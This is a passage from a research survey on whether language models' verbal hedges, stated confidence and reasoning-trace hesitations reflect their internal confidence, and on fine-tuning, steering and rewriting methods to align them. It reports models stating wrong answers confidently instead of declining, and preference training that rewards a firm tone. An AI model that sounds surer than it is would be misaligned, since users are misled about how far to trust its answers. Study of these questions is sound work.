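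A year later, *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) looked at individual hedges. It defined a hedge's confidence as the percentage of answers containing it that are correct. For example, GPT-4o used "fairly certain" in 31 answers to a set of yes-or-no questions, and 20 of those answers were right, so the hedge's confidence on that set was about 65%.

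Researchers tested seven models on seven datasets, using the accuracy of answers with each hedge on one set of questions to predict accuracy on another. The average calibration error was 8 percentage points within a dataset and 18 across datasets. When the models stated a percentage instead, the error was 17 points. The comparison within a dataset isn't quite fair to the percentages, because the researchers took them at face value but had worked out what each hedge meant from the same kind of question.

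The order of the hedges was inconsistent across datasets, with an average rank agreement of only 0.21. More accurate models tended to have a more consistent order (r = 0.75), but this correlation is only a rough guide because it is based on seven models.

Liu, Zong and colleagues also found that answers with different hedges had similar accuracies, and took this as a failure to express doubt. Only 4 of the 49 combinations of model and dataset had any common hedge whose answers were right less than 10% of the time. But some of this similarity comes from the tests themselves, because most of the datasets were multiple choice and two had only yes-or-no questions. A model that knows nothing gets about half of the yes-or-no questions right, so its answers would be far more than 10% accurate even if it honestly said "I have no idea" each time.

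The overall result is similar to the one for internal confidence, though the two studies measured different things on mostly different models. A developer who deploys a model for one narrow job could measure what its hedges mean in that job and make some use of them, but the measurements won't apply to a different job.

### Seven languages

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared models' hedges with other signs of confidence in English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Mandarin and Hindi. They asked 23 versions of openly available models (1 to 32 billion parameters) the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each language. For each answer, they recorded the probability the model assigned to its chosen option, how often it chose that option in ten tries, the percentage confidence it stated, and its hedge. They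 used native speakers' ratings to convert the hedges to probabilities.

The option probabilities matched accuracy best, followed by repeated answers and then hedges. Stated percentages matched it worst, and models favoured multiples of five. Some models stated a confidence below 25% on questions with four options, where a blind guess would be right 25% of the time.

Asking for a hedge also affected the internal signal. The gap between option probability and accuracy averaged 0.11 on the plain questions and 0.28 when the models wrote a hedge with their choice. A tester who measures internal confidence under one prompt and collects hedges under another may therefore be comparing two different states of the model.

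Hedges did better in a smaller check without answer options, where their average error was 0.49, against 0.54 for token probabilities. Both errors are so large that the ranking hardly matters. The method may also be unfair to hedges, because it treats each one as a range of probabilities and penalizes it for being vague even when its average is right. Token probabilities are single numbers, so they avoid this penalty.

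English had the best calibration, significantly better than every other language except French, and language still made a difference after the researchers allowed for accuracy. Terranova and colleagues conclude that models "cannot faithfully translate their uncertainty into words". Their results make that plausible, but the researchers didn't test it directly. They compared each signal with whether the answer was correct, not with the other signals, so badly calibrated words may only reflect badly calibrated internal confidence. The models were small to medium-sized, so the figures may not hold for the strongest ones.

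### Answering or declining

Newer models have more knowledge, but some still usually answer when they lack a fact. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions from many fields. The "hallucination rate" is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it fails to answer correctly.

*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) put it at 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, and at 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, both at high effort. These models came out within months of each other, so developers evidently have considerable control over how often a model guesses.

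Knowing more doesn't make a model more likely to admit when it doesn't know an answer. Artificial Analysis's overall index for the test adds points for right answers, deducts points for wrong ones and leaves refusals unscored. In late 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the test, at 68%, but came third on the index with 46 points, behind Gemini 4 Carbon with 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 48. If the index is simply the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.1 got about 22% of the questions wrong and declined only about 10%.

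These rates measure whether a model answers or declines, but not how it hedges. If the year was 1988, "It was certainly 1987" and "it was possibly 1987" are both guesses, though the second is far less misleading. A model with a rate of 4% may still state every answer it gives in the same firm tone. A low rate is also not good in itself, because a model can achieve it by refusing questions it could have answered.

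Declining to answer is still useful evidence about honesty, since it is a model's strongest expression of doubt. It also fits the finding that models are better at choosing whether to express doubt than at showing how much they have. But a person who is 60% sure can say so, and a test that allows only an answer or a refusal can't record that.

### Why hedges come loose from confidence

Models learn hedges from text in which people use them to be polite and avoid blame as well as to express uncertainty, and people's habits differ between kinds of writing. Ulmer and colleagues counted common hedges and percentages in several kinds of text and found that the mix varied quite a lot. For example, 100% is extremely common in newspaper articles, often in quotations from people saying how certain they are, while 50% is much more common in books, Reddit comments and legal contracts than in research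 papers. A model that has learned these patterns will hedge partly according to the kind of text it is writing. When Ulmer and colleagues asked six models 100 questions from each of several academic subjects, the way the models expressed uncertainty changed with the subject.

Models may also have trouble putting a probability into words, even when they don't have to consult their own confidence. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models simulated forecasts, each made up of 100 sampled probabilities, on topics such as floods, cancer and restaurants. The models had to pick one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the forecast was.

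The models usually chose the same phrase when they saw the same forecast again, but their phrases didn't reliably follow the order of the probabilities. Giving them the most likely value directly, with a figure for the amount of evidence behind it, made them less sensitive to the topic but didn't solve the problem. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues therefore attribute the problem to how the models choose words, not how they calculate. If they are right, a model with perfect access to its own confidence would still choose hedges poorly.

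The models did much worse on certainty than on likelihood, but the evidence on certainty is weaker. The simulated forecasts were all fairly precise. For a probability near one half, the standard deviation was about 7 percentage points in the least certain forecasts and under 2 in the most certain. A sensible person might call all of them "highly certain", but the scoring penalized a model for phrases it never used. Most of the nine models were also small, although one was GPT-5.4.

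Training on human preferences also encourages models to answer more firmly. Developers commonly have people compare pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict which answer they prefer, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Zhou and colleagues found that the original models in the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families produced more hedges than expressions of certainty, while the versions trained on human preferences did the reverse. They also found that a public reward model scored plain statements 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86.

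They then looked at the human choices behind that reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected answers and 4.47% of the preferred ones. The raters marked down doubt but didn't favour emphatic certainty, choosing plain answers slightly more often.

The difference in the human data is small, and raters may have rejected some hedged answers for their errors rather than their tone, since hedged answers are more often wrong. The reward model's scores are harder to explain that way, because Zhou and colleagues gave it only openings such as "I think it's", which contain no answer. But they tested only one reward model, and a fragment is an odd thing for it to score.

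Ulmer and colleagues describe a later study by Leng and colleagues (2025) that comes closer to isolating the effect of tone. Adding a statement of high confidence to the answer people had rejected could make a model prefer it to the one they had chosen. The study found this bias in both a reward model and a language model trained directly on human preferences. Both studies predate the models of late 2026, whose developers may have corrected for this bias.

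However, preference training can't be the whole explanation. Terranova and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions had better-calibrated hedges and stated percentages than the original models, but less well-calibrated internal probabilities. The original models in Zhou and colleagues' study hedged more, but the researchers counted the hedges without checking whether they came where the models were least sure. Removing the raters' bias would probably bring back more hedges, but developers would still have to teach a model where to put them.

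## Hesitation words and length in reasoning traces

Unlike a standard model, a reasoning model can in a sense pause over a hard question, because it may write a few hundred tokens of reasoning before answering one question and ten thousand before answering another.

Traces also contain words that look like human hesitation. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) describes how a reasoning model often reaches an answer and then carries on, checking the result or trying another approach. The model marks these turns with words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively". These words differ somewhat from hedges. "Wait" is closer to a restart in speech, since it interrupts a line of thought without weakening any particular claim.

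### Trace length and difficulty

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared the length of models' reasoning traces with the time people took on the same problems. The main test used 400 visual puzzles that people solved by editing grids. Puzzles that took people longer tended to produce longer traces, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.30 across five reasoning models. For DeepSeek-V3, which writes no separate trace, the correlation between human time and output length was −0.05. Trace length therefore reflects only a little of the difficulty that people experience.

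People and models differed more when an attempt failed. On the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones. The models' failed traces were about 26% longer than their successful ones. Some people seem to have given up early. Among failed human attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 grid edits and the slowest quarter had 79. Wang suggests that people stop when further work no longer seems worthwhile, while the models' training may favour continuing.

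A person may stop working on a problem quickly because it was easy or because it seemed hopeless, as with a quick "I don't know" in Smith and Clark's quiz. If models rarely give up early, a short trace is a clearer sign that the problem was easy.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Each model tried each puzzle only once, so Wang compared models that failed a puzzle with other models that solved it, rather than one model's successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle. Successes were also rare. QwQ-32B, for example, failed 380 of its 400 puzzles. A test of intuitive reasoning gave similar results, but in a test of relational reasoning, whether successful traces were longer or shorter than failed ones depended on how Wang set up the analysis.

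The link between length and error also appears in models without reasoning training. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) measured it with AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer is longer than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 means that length does not help tell wrong answers from right ones. On 500 mathematics problems, eight models scored between 0.84 and 0.93, and the average was almost the same with reasoning training (0.87) as without it (0.88). Ordinary models also write out their working when they do mathematics, so the link probably depends on whether the task lets length vary.

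Those high AUROC scores fell by 0.08 to 0.22 when the researchers fitted the signal on one benchmark and applied it to another. Length transferred worst of the signals they measured. It is also a weak guide to whether any single answer is correct. In *U-Space* (2026), the median incorrect trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median correct one, depending on the benchmark, but the two groups' lengths overlapped substantially.

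### Using length to decide when to ask a person

In *Fail Fast, or Ask*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) gave three reasoning models 500 of the hardest problems from a mathematics benchmark. They passed the questions with the longest traces to a hypothetical human expert and measured the models' error rates on the rest.

| Model | Average output (tokens) | Errors on all questions | Errors after deferring the longest traces |
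|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 10,800 | 2.8% | about 1% (7.5% deferred) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9,800 | 5.8% | about 3% (20% deferred) |
| OpenAI o3 | 2,200 | 3.8% | no improvement |

Roughly ten of Qwen3's 14 errors were among its 37 or so longest traces. Deferring the same number of questions at random would have caught about one error.

Zellinger and Thomson guess that length didn't help with o3 because OpenAI had optimised its reasoning in ways the developers of the other two models had not, which would fit o3's much shorter outputs. But o3 made only about 19 errors on the test, so a modest benefit could have been hard to see. If the guess is right, training a model to reason more efficiently may also remove a useful sign of doubt.

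A long trace doesn't usually cause the error that follows it. Zellinger and Thomson cite evidence that making a model write more tends to improve its accuracy, even though its longest traces are the least accurate. They compare this to hospitals, where the sickest patients get the strongest medicine, so the medicine can look harmful if you ignore how ill the patients were.

### Are hesitation words more common in wrong traces?

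How informative "wait" is depends partly on how often a model writes it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how models respond to factual errors, found the word in over 95% of traces from Qwen 3.5 models, 17.6% from Mistral 4 Small, 5.9% from Gemma 4 E4B and 2.7% from Gemini 2.5 Pro. A single "wait" might therefore be worth noticing in a Gemini trace but is almost meaningless in one from Qwen 3.5.

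Reasoning training makes models acknowledge uncertainty more often. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary ones from seven model families. Depending on the model and test, the reasoning models acknowledged uncertainty in 25% to 85% of responses, compared with 4% to 28% for the ordinary ones. Yet the two groups had similar scores for confidence calibration, at 66.1% and 67.9% on one set of mathematics problems.

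Within a model, hesitation words tend to be more common in traces that end in wrong answers. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) measured how likely a model was to begin each new paragraph of its trace with a given word. For a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the average probability of "wait" was 15.4% in traces with correct answers and 25.8% in traces with wrong ones. For QwQ-32B, the average probability of "alternatively" was 7.8% in correct traces and 17.8% in wrong ones. "Therefore" was more likely in correct traces from both models.

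The words associated with errors were nearly the same in the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1. They varied more between models of the same size that were trained differently. What "wait" indicates therefore seems to depend more on a model's training than on its capability.

These averages don't separate hesitation from the difficulty of the problem or the length of the trace. In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) report that phrases for abandoning an approach are 4.1 to 4.3 times as common in incorrect traces. In the appendix, they attribute that figure to one word, "alternatively", in traces from Nvidia's Nemotron models. They count such phrases per trace, and incorrect traces are longer, so the longer traces would contain more of almost any word.

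To control for length, researchers sorted 960 traces from a small Nemotron model into five groups by word count. Within each group, the rate of phrases such as "wait", "hmm" and "not sure" was about 0.5 per 100 words whether the answer was right or wrong. Phrases for abandoning an approach were too rare to matter much, at under 0.08 per 100 words.

Repeated calculation was still associated with wrong answers after controlling for length. In the shortest group, the model repeated earlier calculations 14.6 times per 100 words in incorrect traces, compared with 4.9 times in correct ones. The gap held in every group except the longest. Repeated calculation was therefore a better sign of error in this model than the word "wait".

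Wang found more hesitation words in failed traces than in successful ones of the same length. After also controlling for the puzzle and the model, Wang found 0.43 more of them per 1,000 characters in wrong traces on the visual puzzles. On the relational reasoning task, the clearer difference was that wrong traces were more repetitive. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) also found that words such as "might" and "could" were denser in models' incorrect explanations. It interprets these words both as filler that covers for missing logic and as a partly successful expression of doubt, but word counts can't distinguish between the two.

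The link between hesitation words and errors sometimes holds after controlling for length, but it depends on the task and the model. Developers may still find the words useful for a narrow purpose. *TrigReason* (2026), for example, describes a system that uses a list of hesitation words to detect when a small reasoning model is having difficulty and a larger one should help.

### Hesitating after the answer has settled

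If hesitation words expressed current doubt, they should become rarer once a model has settled on its answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, using three open models on mathematics, logic and science questions. They cut each trace off after every sentence in turn, made the model answer immediately, and recorded the answer and its probability.

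Confidence usually rose in one jump. In traces from gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise after a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the largest rise the commitment boundary. It came after 13% to 23% of the trace in Gemma 4, and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b. Much of what the models wrote after this boundary made almost no difference to the answer.

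Sentences began with words such as "wait", "but" and "check" about as often after the boundary as before it. None of these words became consistently more or less common across all three models. A reader therefore can't tell from the word "wait" alone whether the answer is still open.

This test has limits. The researchers kept only traces in which the reasoning substantially raised the model's confidence, and dropped questions the model could answer correctly without it. Forcing an answer may also make a model look more settled than it otherwise would. And the text after the boundary may have effects the test couldn't detect, such as adjusting the model's confidence or helping it with later questions.

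Hwang and colleagues found a similar jump and used it to distinguish two uses of "wait". Before the jump, "wait" tends to introduce a change of direction, as in "Wait, but in this case", which they call a "rethink" use. Afterwards it tends to introduce a check on an answer the model already has, as in "Wait, but let me double-check", which they call a "recall" use. People similarly pause to make sure of what they are about to say, like the teacher who pauses before announcing an F.

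A rethinking "wait" isn't always productive either. Hwang and colleagues compared the DeepSeek-R1 model, trained on about 800,000 examples, with s1.1-32B, trained on about 1,000 reasoning traces. The s1.1-32B model wrote about one and a half times as many rethinking "wait"s, but each was only about a quarter as likely to come before a large rise in the probability of the correct answer. It seems to have learned to write "wait" but learned less well when to write it.

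Even so, hesitation words, like long traces, can signal difficulty and also help a model overcome it. When Hwang and colleagues stopped models from writing words associated with errors, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 fell from 81.0% to 77.3% and that of QwQ-32B from 74.7% to 70.1%, but the accuracy of s1.1-32B rose slightly, from 70.2% to 71.2%.

### What happens inside the model before "wait"

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, examined the hidden states of one small reasoning model just before it wrote "wait". They trained a tool to break those states into 32,768 features, then selected the 50 that most raised the likelihood of "wait" and the 50 that most lowered it.

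They then strengthened or weakened the features one at a time while the model looked for three prime numbers that add up to 100. Depending on the feature, the model started again, double-checked, wrapped up its answer or wrote "I don't know" over and over. Some features that made "wait" less likely were associated with expressions of uncertainty, so "wait" and "I'm not sure" may have partly separate causes inside the model.

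The experiment shows that something in the model's hidden states controls whether and how it hesitates in writing, but not that this something is doubt. A feature could make a model write "I don't know" without changing its confidence in its answer, and Troitskii and colleagues didn't measure internal confidence.

### Do traces sound as sure as the model is?

Gani and colleagues directly compared the wording of traces with the models' internal confidence, which they estimated from token probabilities, hidden states and sampling consistency. They tested seven models, including two ordinary models for comparison, on five datasets covering competition mathematics, expert questions, graduate-level science, law and multi-step puzzles.

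Sampled reasoning traces are difficult to compare because two attempts at a problem may take completely different steps. Gani and colleagues therefore kept the original trace up to a given step, had the model continue from there ten times, and counted how many continuations agreed with the original next step. They did this for up to 20 steps in each trace.

The table gives averages over the five datasets for the two models in the main comparison. The faithfulness scores use cMFG*, which covers only the confidence levels a model reaches.

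| Measure | DeepSeek-R1-8B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness of the trace | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Confidence from hidden states | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Confidence from token probabilities | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Confidence from sampling | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Faithfulness by hidden states | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Faithfulness by token probabilities | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Faithfulness by sampling | 0.66 | 0.67 |

The choice of estimator even changes which model appears more confident. DeepSeek-R1-8B does by token probabilities, and QwQ-32B does by the other two estimators. Whether QwQ-32B sounds too cautious also depends on the estimator, because its decisiveness of 0.63 is close to its confidence by token probabilities but far below its confidence by hidden states.

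As with ordinary models, faithfulness scores of around 0.7 don't show that the wording follows confidence. The rank correlations between decisiveness and confidence are more informative. From step to step, they were 0.45 when confidence was measured by token probabilities, 0.21 by hidden states and 0.16 by sampling. Token probabilities may correlate best partly because they depend on the exact wording, which decisiveness also measures.

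The traces were no less decisive on questions that the models usually got wrong. DeepSeek-R1-8B had a decisiveness of 0.67 on the legal questions, where it was right 76% of the time, and 0.68 on the expert questions, where it was right 6% of the time. Its estimated internal confidence barely changed either, so the problem is mainly poor calibration rather than a failure to express uncertainty.

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary models with versions trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1. Each cell below gives the figures before and after that training.

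| Model and questions | Median tokens | Decisiveness | Confidence from hidden states | Confidence from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 1,300 → 9,900 | 0.79 → 0.63 | 0.88 → 0.88 | 0.78 → 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, science | 800 → 7,300 | 0.80 → 0.46 | 0.84 → 0.89 | 0.74 → 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 900 → 9,600 | 0.97 → 0.75 | 0.94 → 0.93 | 0.96 → 0.87 |
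| Qwen2.5 7B, science | 800 → 8,100 | 0.96 → 0.58 | 0.91 → 0.93 | 0.91 → 0.82 |

After reasoning training, the models sounded much more hesitant, but their internal confidence stayed high, so Gani and colleagues conclude that the added caution was not faithful. This is clearest for Llama, whose confidence stayed the same or rose by both estimates. Qwen2.5's confidence, as estimated from token probabilities, fell, but by much less than its decisiveness.

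The scoring may exaggerate the mismatch. One of the judge's worked examples gives a pair of questions a decisiveness of 0.011, so a step that is only a question, such as whether there is another case to consider, could count as extreme doubt even though it makes no claim. These models also learned to reason by copying another model's traces, including its hesitations, which is a likely way to pick up the words without the doubt. A model that learned to reason through trial and error might show less of a mismatch.

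But copying doesn't always widen the gap between how certain a model sounds and how confident it is. Training Qwen3-8B on DeepSeek-R1's traces narrowed the gap by making the model sound more certain and lowering its confidence, as measured by token probabilities. It scored 0.79 for faithfulness on the expert questions, compared with 0.55 for the standard Qwen3-8B. The full DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.74 and sounded less sure than the model trained on its traces, so developers can't assume that such a model hedges the way its teacher does.

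Gani and colleagues also tried two prompts that had made ordinary models more faithful, including the most consistently successful one from *MetaFaith*. The prompts improved the reasoning models' accuracy but barely changed their average faithfulness on any estimator used.

### Which sign is closest to an involuntary one?

Training can easily reduce hesitation words. Lee and colleagues rewarded a model for reasoning that led towards a correct answer and penalised reasoning that led away from one. The model used 14% fewer hesitation words per 100 tokens and 41% fewer phrases for abandoning an approach than with a standard training method. The traces were the same length, and average accuracy rose slightly, from 58.1% to 59.4%.

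Length is harder to remove, at least up to the point where the answer settles. Scalena and colleagues changed 20% of the numbers in the working that gpt-oss-20b had written before its commitment boundary, and the model kept its original answer only 61% of the time. When they changed the same share after the boundary, it kept its answer 95% of the time. On such problems the model needs the earlier working to reach its answer, much as a person needs time to search for a word. The later working is more like what the person says after finding the word.

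The length of the working before the boundary is therefore the closest thing in a trace to an involuntary pause. It also seems to reflect changes of answer. On one set of mathematics problems, traces in which gpt-oss-20b confidently settled on another answer before its final one averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for the rest. Like a human pause, the working is easy to lengthen for no reason, but a model can't always shorten it and still get the answer.

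Users can't see this boundary, but developers can estimate it with a probe on the model's hidden states. Scalena and colleagues' probes located it to within two sentences in 92% of mathematics traces for gpt-oss-20b and 98% for Qwen3-14B, but only 62% for Gemma 4. It would be useful to know whether length up to the boundary predicts errors better than total length does.

Little of this hesitation seems to reach the final answer, which is usually a short summary of the working. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) studied how models answer when nobody has asked them to hedge, and found that they hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. The wording separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.56. When questions left out a necessary detail, only 27 of 471 answers pointed out the gap or stated what the model had assumed. These figures show that users can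 expect to see little doubt in final answers, but they don't show whether the models had expressed doubt in a trace and then left it out.

Even when a service hides the trace, the user can still notice the delay. The models that Zellinger and Thomson tested averaged 68 to 126 seconds per question, and DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 took longer on questions that a separate, ordinary model was less sure of. A user who waits two minutes for an answer that normally takes twenty seconds has some reason to check it. But like a listener judging a stranger's "um", the user has to know what is normal for that model and kind of question. A busy server can also cause the same delay.

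## Attaching hedges to measured confidence by fine-tuning, steering and rewriting

If a model's hedges don't match its confidence, a developer can measure the confidence and make the wording match. The three main methods are training the model to hedge according to its measured confidence, altering its hidden states while it writes, and having another model rewrite the finished answer.

### The first attempt

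Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) started this line of work in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. They measured how often GPT-3 got each type of arithmetic question right, then trained it to state that rate as its confidence. If it got 19% of one type right, it learned to write "Confidence: 19%" after every answer of that type. Five verbal labels worked about as well as numbers. Names such as "john" and "sam" worked slightly better as labels than "low" and "high", so the model seems to have learned what each label stood for without much help from the words' ordinary meanings.

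"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on addition and subtraction questions, where its median accuracy was 21%. The paper then tested it on questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime below 100, where its median accuracy was 65%. On these easier questions GPT-3 was underconfident, but the mean squared error of its stated confidence was 0.22, compared with 0.34 for always stating the single figure that had worked best in training. On multiplication and division, it did no better than the single figure.

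A label based on the type of question can also be wrong for a particular answer. If GPT-3 often gets two-digit multiplication wrong, it learns to express doubt about 10 × 10 = 100. That doubt may be calibrated on average, but it isn't faithful if the model would give the same answer every time.

### Faithful Uncertainty Tuning

In October 2025, Eikema and colleagues instead took the labels from the model's own repeated answers. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, builds training examples in five steps, illustrated here with the question of who directed the film *Anything Else*.

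1. The model answers ten times. Suppose nine answers name Woody Allen and one names someone else.
2. A program splits each answer into separate claims. Each answer here makes only one. (The researchers skipped this step in practice, because at least 98% of their short answers made a single claim.)
3. A checking model compares each claim with the other nine answers. Eight of them agree with a "Woody Allen" answer, so its confidence is 8/9, or 0.89. All nine contradict the odd one out, so its confidence is 0.
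4. A table of what people mean by such words turns 0.89 into "very likely" and 0 into "impossible".
5. Another language model works the hedge into the sentence: "It is very likely that Woody Allen directed *Anything Else*." In a cheaper version, a template adds "It is very likely" at the end.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on these sentences. The method needs no answer key because it never checks whether Woody Allen is the right answer. The trained model also writes its hedge in one pass, without sampling.

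They trained three open models on 5,654 PopQA questions and tested them on 932 others. The table gives their faithfulness scores (cMFG).

| Method | Tülu 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Prompt asking for hedges | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Trained, hedge at the end | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Trained, hedge worked in | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The largest model's hedges seem to follow its confidence. Its score of 0.78 is only slightly above the 0.75 that a constant hedge can get, but the model used all nine hedges in the table of meanings. Assigning the same mix of hedges at random would score only about 0.63 if every level of confidence occurred.

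Training changed the answers little. Accuracy for OLMo 2 13B fell by between 0.4 and 3.6 percentage points, depending on the dataset and version. Eikema and colleagues also sampled 20 answers per question before and after training and grouped them by meaning. The answers from before and after training differed only slightly more than two sets of answers from the original model.

OLMo 2 13B used "impossible" or "almost impossible" in 54% of its PopQA answers. It got under a quarter of them right, so low confidence was often appropriate. But "It is impossible that Bryan Elsley directed it" denies the answer, whereas a person with a poor guess would say "maybe Bryan Elsley, but I'm probably wrong". The accuracy scoring doesn't detect this problem because it only checks whether a correct name appears in the sentence, so a sentence that called the right answer impossible would count as correct.

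Putting the hedge first may also affect which answer the model gives. If four of ten answers agree and the other six all differ, six of the ten training sentences begin "It is impossible that". A model that always picks the most probable next word may then begin the same way and finish with one of the rarer answers instead of its best guess. This might explain some of the lost accuracy, and a phrase such as "my best guess is" would probably avoid the problem.

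### Steering along a direction for doubt

A model's hidden state at each token can be pictured as a point in space. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that moving this point in one direction makes the model sound less sure, and moving it the opposite way makes it sound more sure.

To find the direction, they asked models trivia questions and had a larger model rate how doubtful each answer sounded. They took the questions with the most and least doubtful answers and averaged the hidden states h at the end of each question, before the model began to answer. The direction is the difference between the averages:

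r = mean h (doubtful answers) − mean h (sure answers)

They scaled r to length 1 and added a multiple of it, αr, to the hidden states as the model wrote. A direction found on one trivia dataset also worked on two others.

This direction controls how unsure the model sounds, which was only moderately related to how unsure it was. Ji and colleagues measured the model's actual uncertainty by semantic entropy, the spread of meanings among repeated answers. The correlation between semantic entropy and doubtful wording averaged about 0.3 for three small models, and was only 0.05 for Llama 3.1 8B on PopQA.

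They then used the gap between the two to set the strength of the steering. If an answer sounded more certain than the entropy warranted and a detector flagged it as a likely error, they steered the model towards sounding less certain. They never steered it towards sounding more certain, so the method can't remove an unnecessary hedge. The table gives averages over three datasets, before and after steering. A confident error is a wrong answer that sounds certain.

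| Model | Confident errors | Correct answers | Refusals | Correlation of wording with entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 48.5% → 46.4% | 19.1% → 27.9% | 0.34 → 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 45.3% → 43.4% | 7.8% → 21.2% | 0.28 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 35.7% → 34.9% | 16.2% → 22.1% | 0.32 → 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 64.1% → 62.9% | 6.1% → 10.1% | 0.60 → 0.76 |

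Confident errors fell by about 30%, but not all of the drop came from better hedging. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, about two thirds of it came from the models no longer giving the wrong answer, mostly because they refused to answer. Steering Llama 3.1 8B in a random direction achieved about three quarters of the reduction on TriviaQA, but only 36% to 40% on the other two datasets. Some of the benefit therefore comes from disturbing the model when it is likely to be wrong, whatever the direction.

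Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, steered in both directions, using percentages instead of hedges. They trained a probe to predict from the hidden states how often a model would get a question right, then steered its stated confidence towards that figure. On mathematics questions, calibration error fell from 14.9 to 3.7 points for Llama 3.1 8B and from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral 7B. These results average 50 statements of confidence per question, so a single statement would be less reliable. The model also had to state its confidence in a separate run, because steering it while it solved the problem made its answers worse.

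Miao and Ungar found that the direction for stated confidence was almost unrelated to the direction that predicted accuracy. The models had useful information about their likely accuracy, but their stated confidence reflected little of it.

Steering can also create doubt that has no basis. In an example from *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026), a model had to give the birth year of the current Dalai Lama and mention any ambiguity in the question. It found none before steering, but after steering towards ambiguity, it wrote that the question could be slightly ambiguous because several people have held the title, even though the question specified the current one. In a similar experiment in *U-Space*, steering made a model lose confidence in part of its reasoning. A developer who steers a model may therefore change its confidence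 as well as its wording, and should measure both again.

### Rewriting the finished answer

Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration, which Yeh and colleagues published in May 2026, edits a model's output without changing the model. They represent readers' interpretations of a hedge as a Beta(α, β) distribution, where the average interpretation is α/(α + β) and a larger α + β means closer agreement. Hedges with Beta(14, 6) and Beta(1.4, 0.6) both average 0.7, but readers agree much more about the first.

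To build their list of hedges, the researchers put each one into sentences that nobody could check, such as "The neighbour is home". Three small language models rated how confident each sentence sounded.

Suppose a model answers the Stanley Cup question 20 times and 16 answers say hockey. The method records this as Beta(16, 4), with an average of 0.8. It then corrects the average μ using questions with known answers:

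logit(μ′) = w · logit(μ) + b, where logit(μ) = ln[μ / (1 − μ)]

Here w and b are numbers chosen to make the corrected confidence μ′ match accuracy. If answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right about 60% of the time, the corrected distribution is Beta(12, 8). The program finds the five hedges whose distributions are closest to this one and gives them to another language model, which rewrites "It is hockey" to sound about 60% sure.

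The correction makes this a method for calibration. A developer who wanted faithfulness in this report's sense could leave it out and match the hedge to 0.8. (Yeh and colleagues use "faithfulness" for something else, namely how little the truth would surprise someone who had believed the wording.)

The distribution describes a hedge well but repeated answers less well, because for repeated answers α + β is always the number of samples. Drawing 40 answers instead of 20 would make the program search for a hedge that readers agree on more closely, though the readers are the same.

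Yeh and colleagues tested five models on three datasets. When confidence was measured from repeated answers, the average calibration error of the wording fell by 45% to 59%. When the correction came from a different dataset, the error fell by 30% to 62%. The wording followed the corrected confidence closely, with a rank correlation above 0.9. However, the language models that judged the rewritten answers had also rated the hedges in the list, so human readers might find that the wording matches the confidence less closely.

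Even after rewriting, the hedges didn't distinguish wrong answers from right ones very well. The probability that a right answer sounded surer than a wrong one rose from 0.51 to 0.64 on MMLU exam questions and from 0.50 to 0.59 on reading comprehension. Hedging at random would give 0.5. Much of the improvement in calibration must therefore have come from making overconfident answers sound less sure in general.

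### Choosing between the methods

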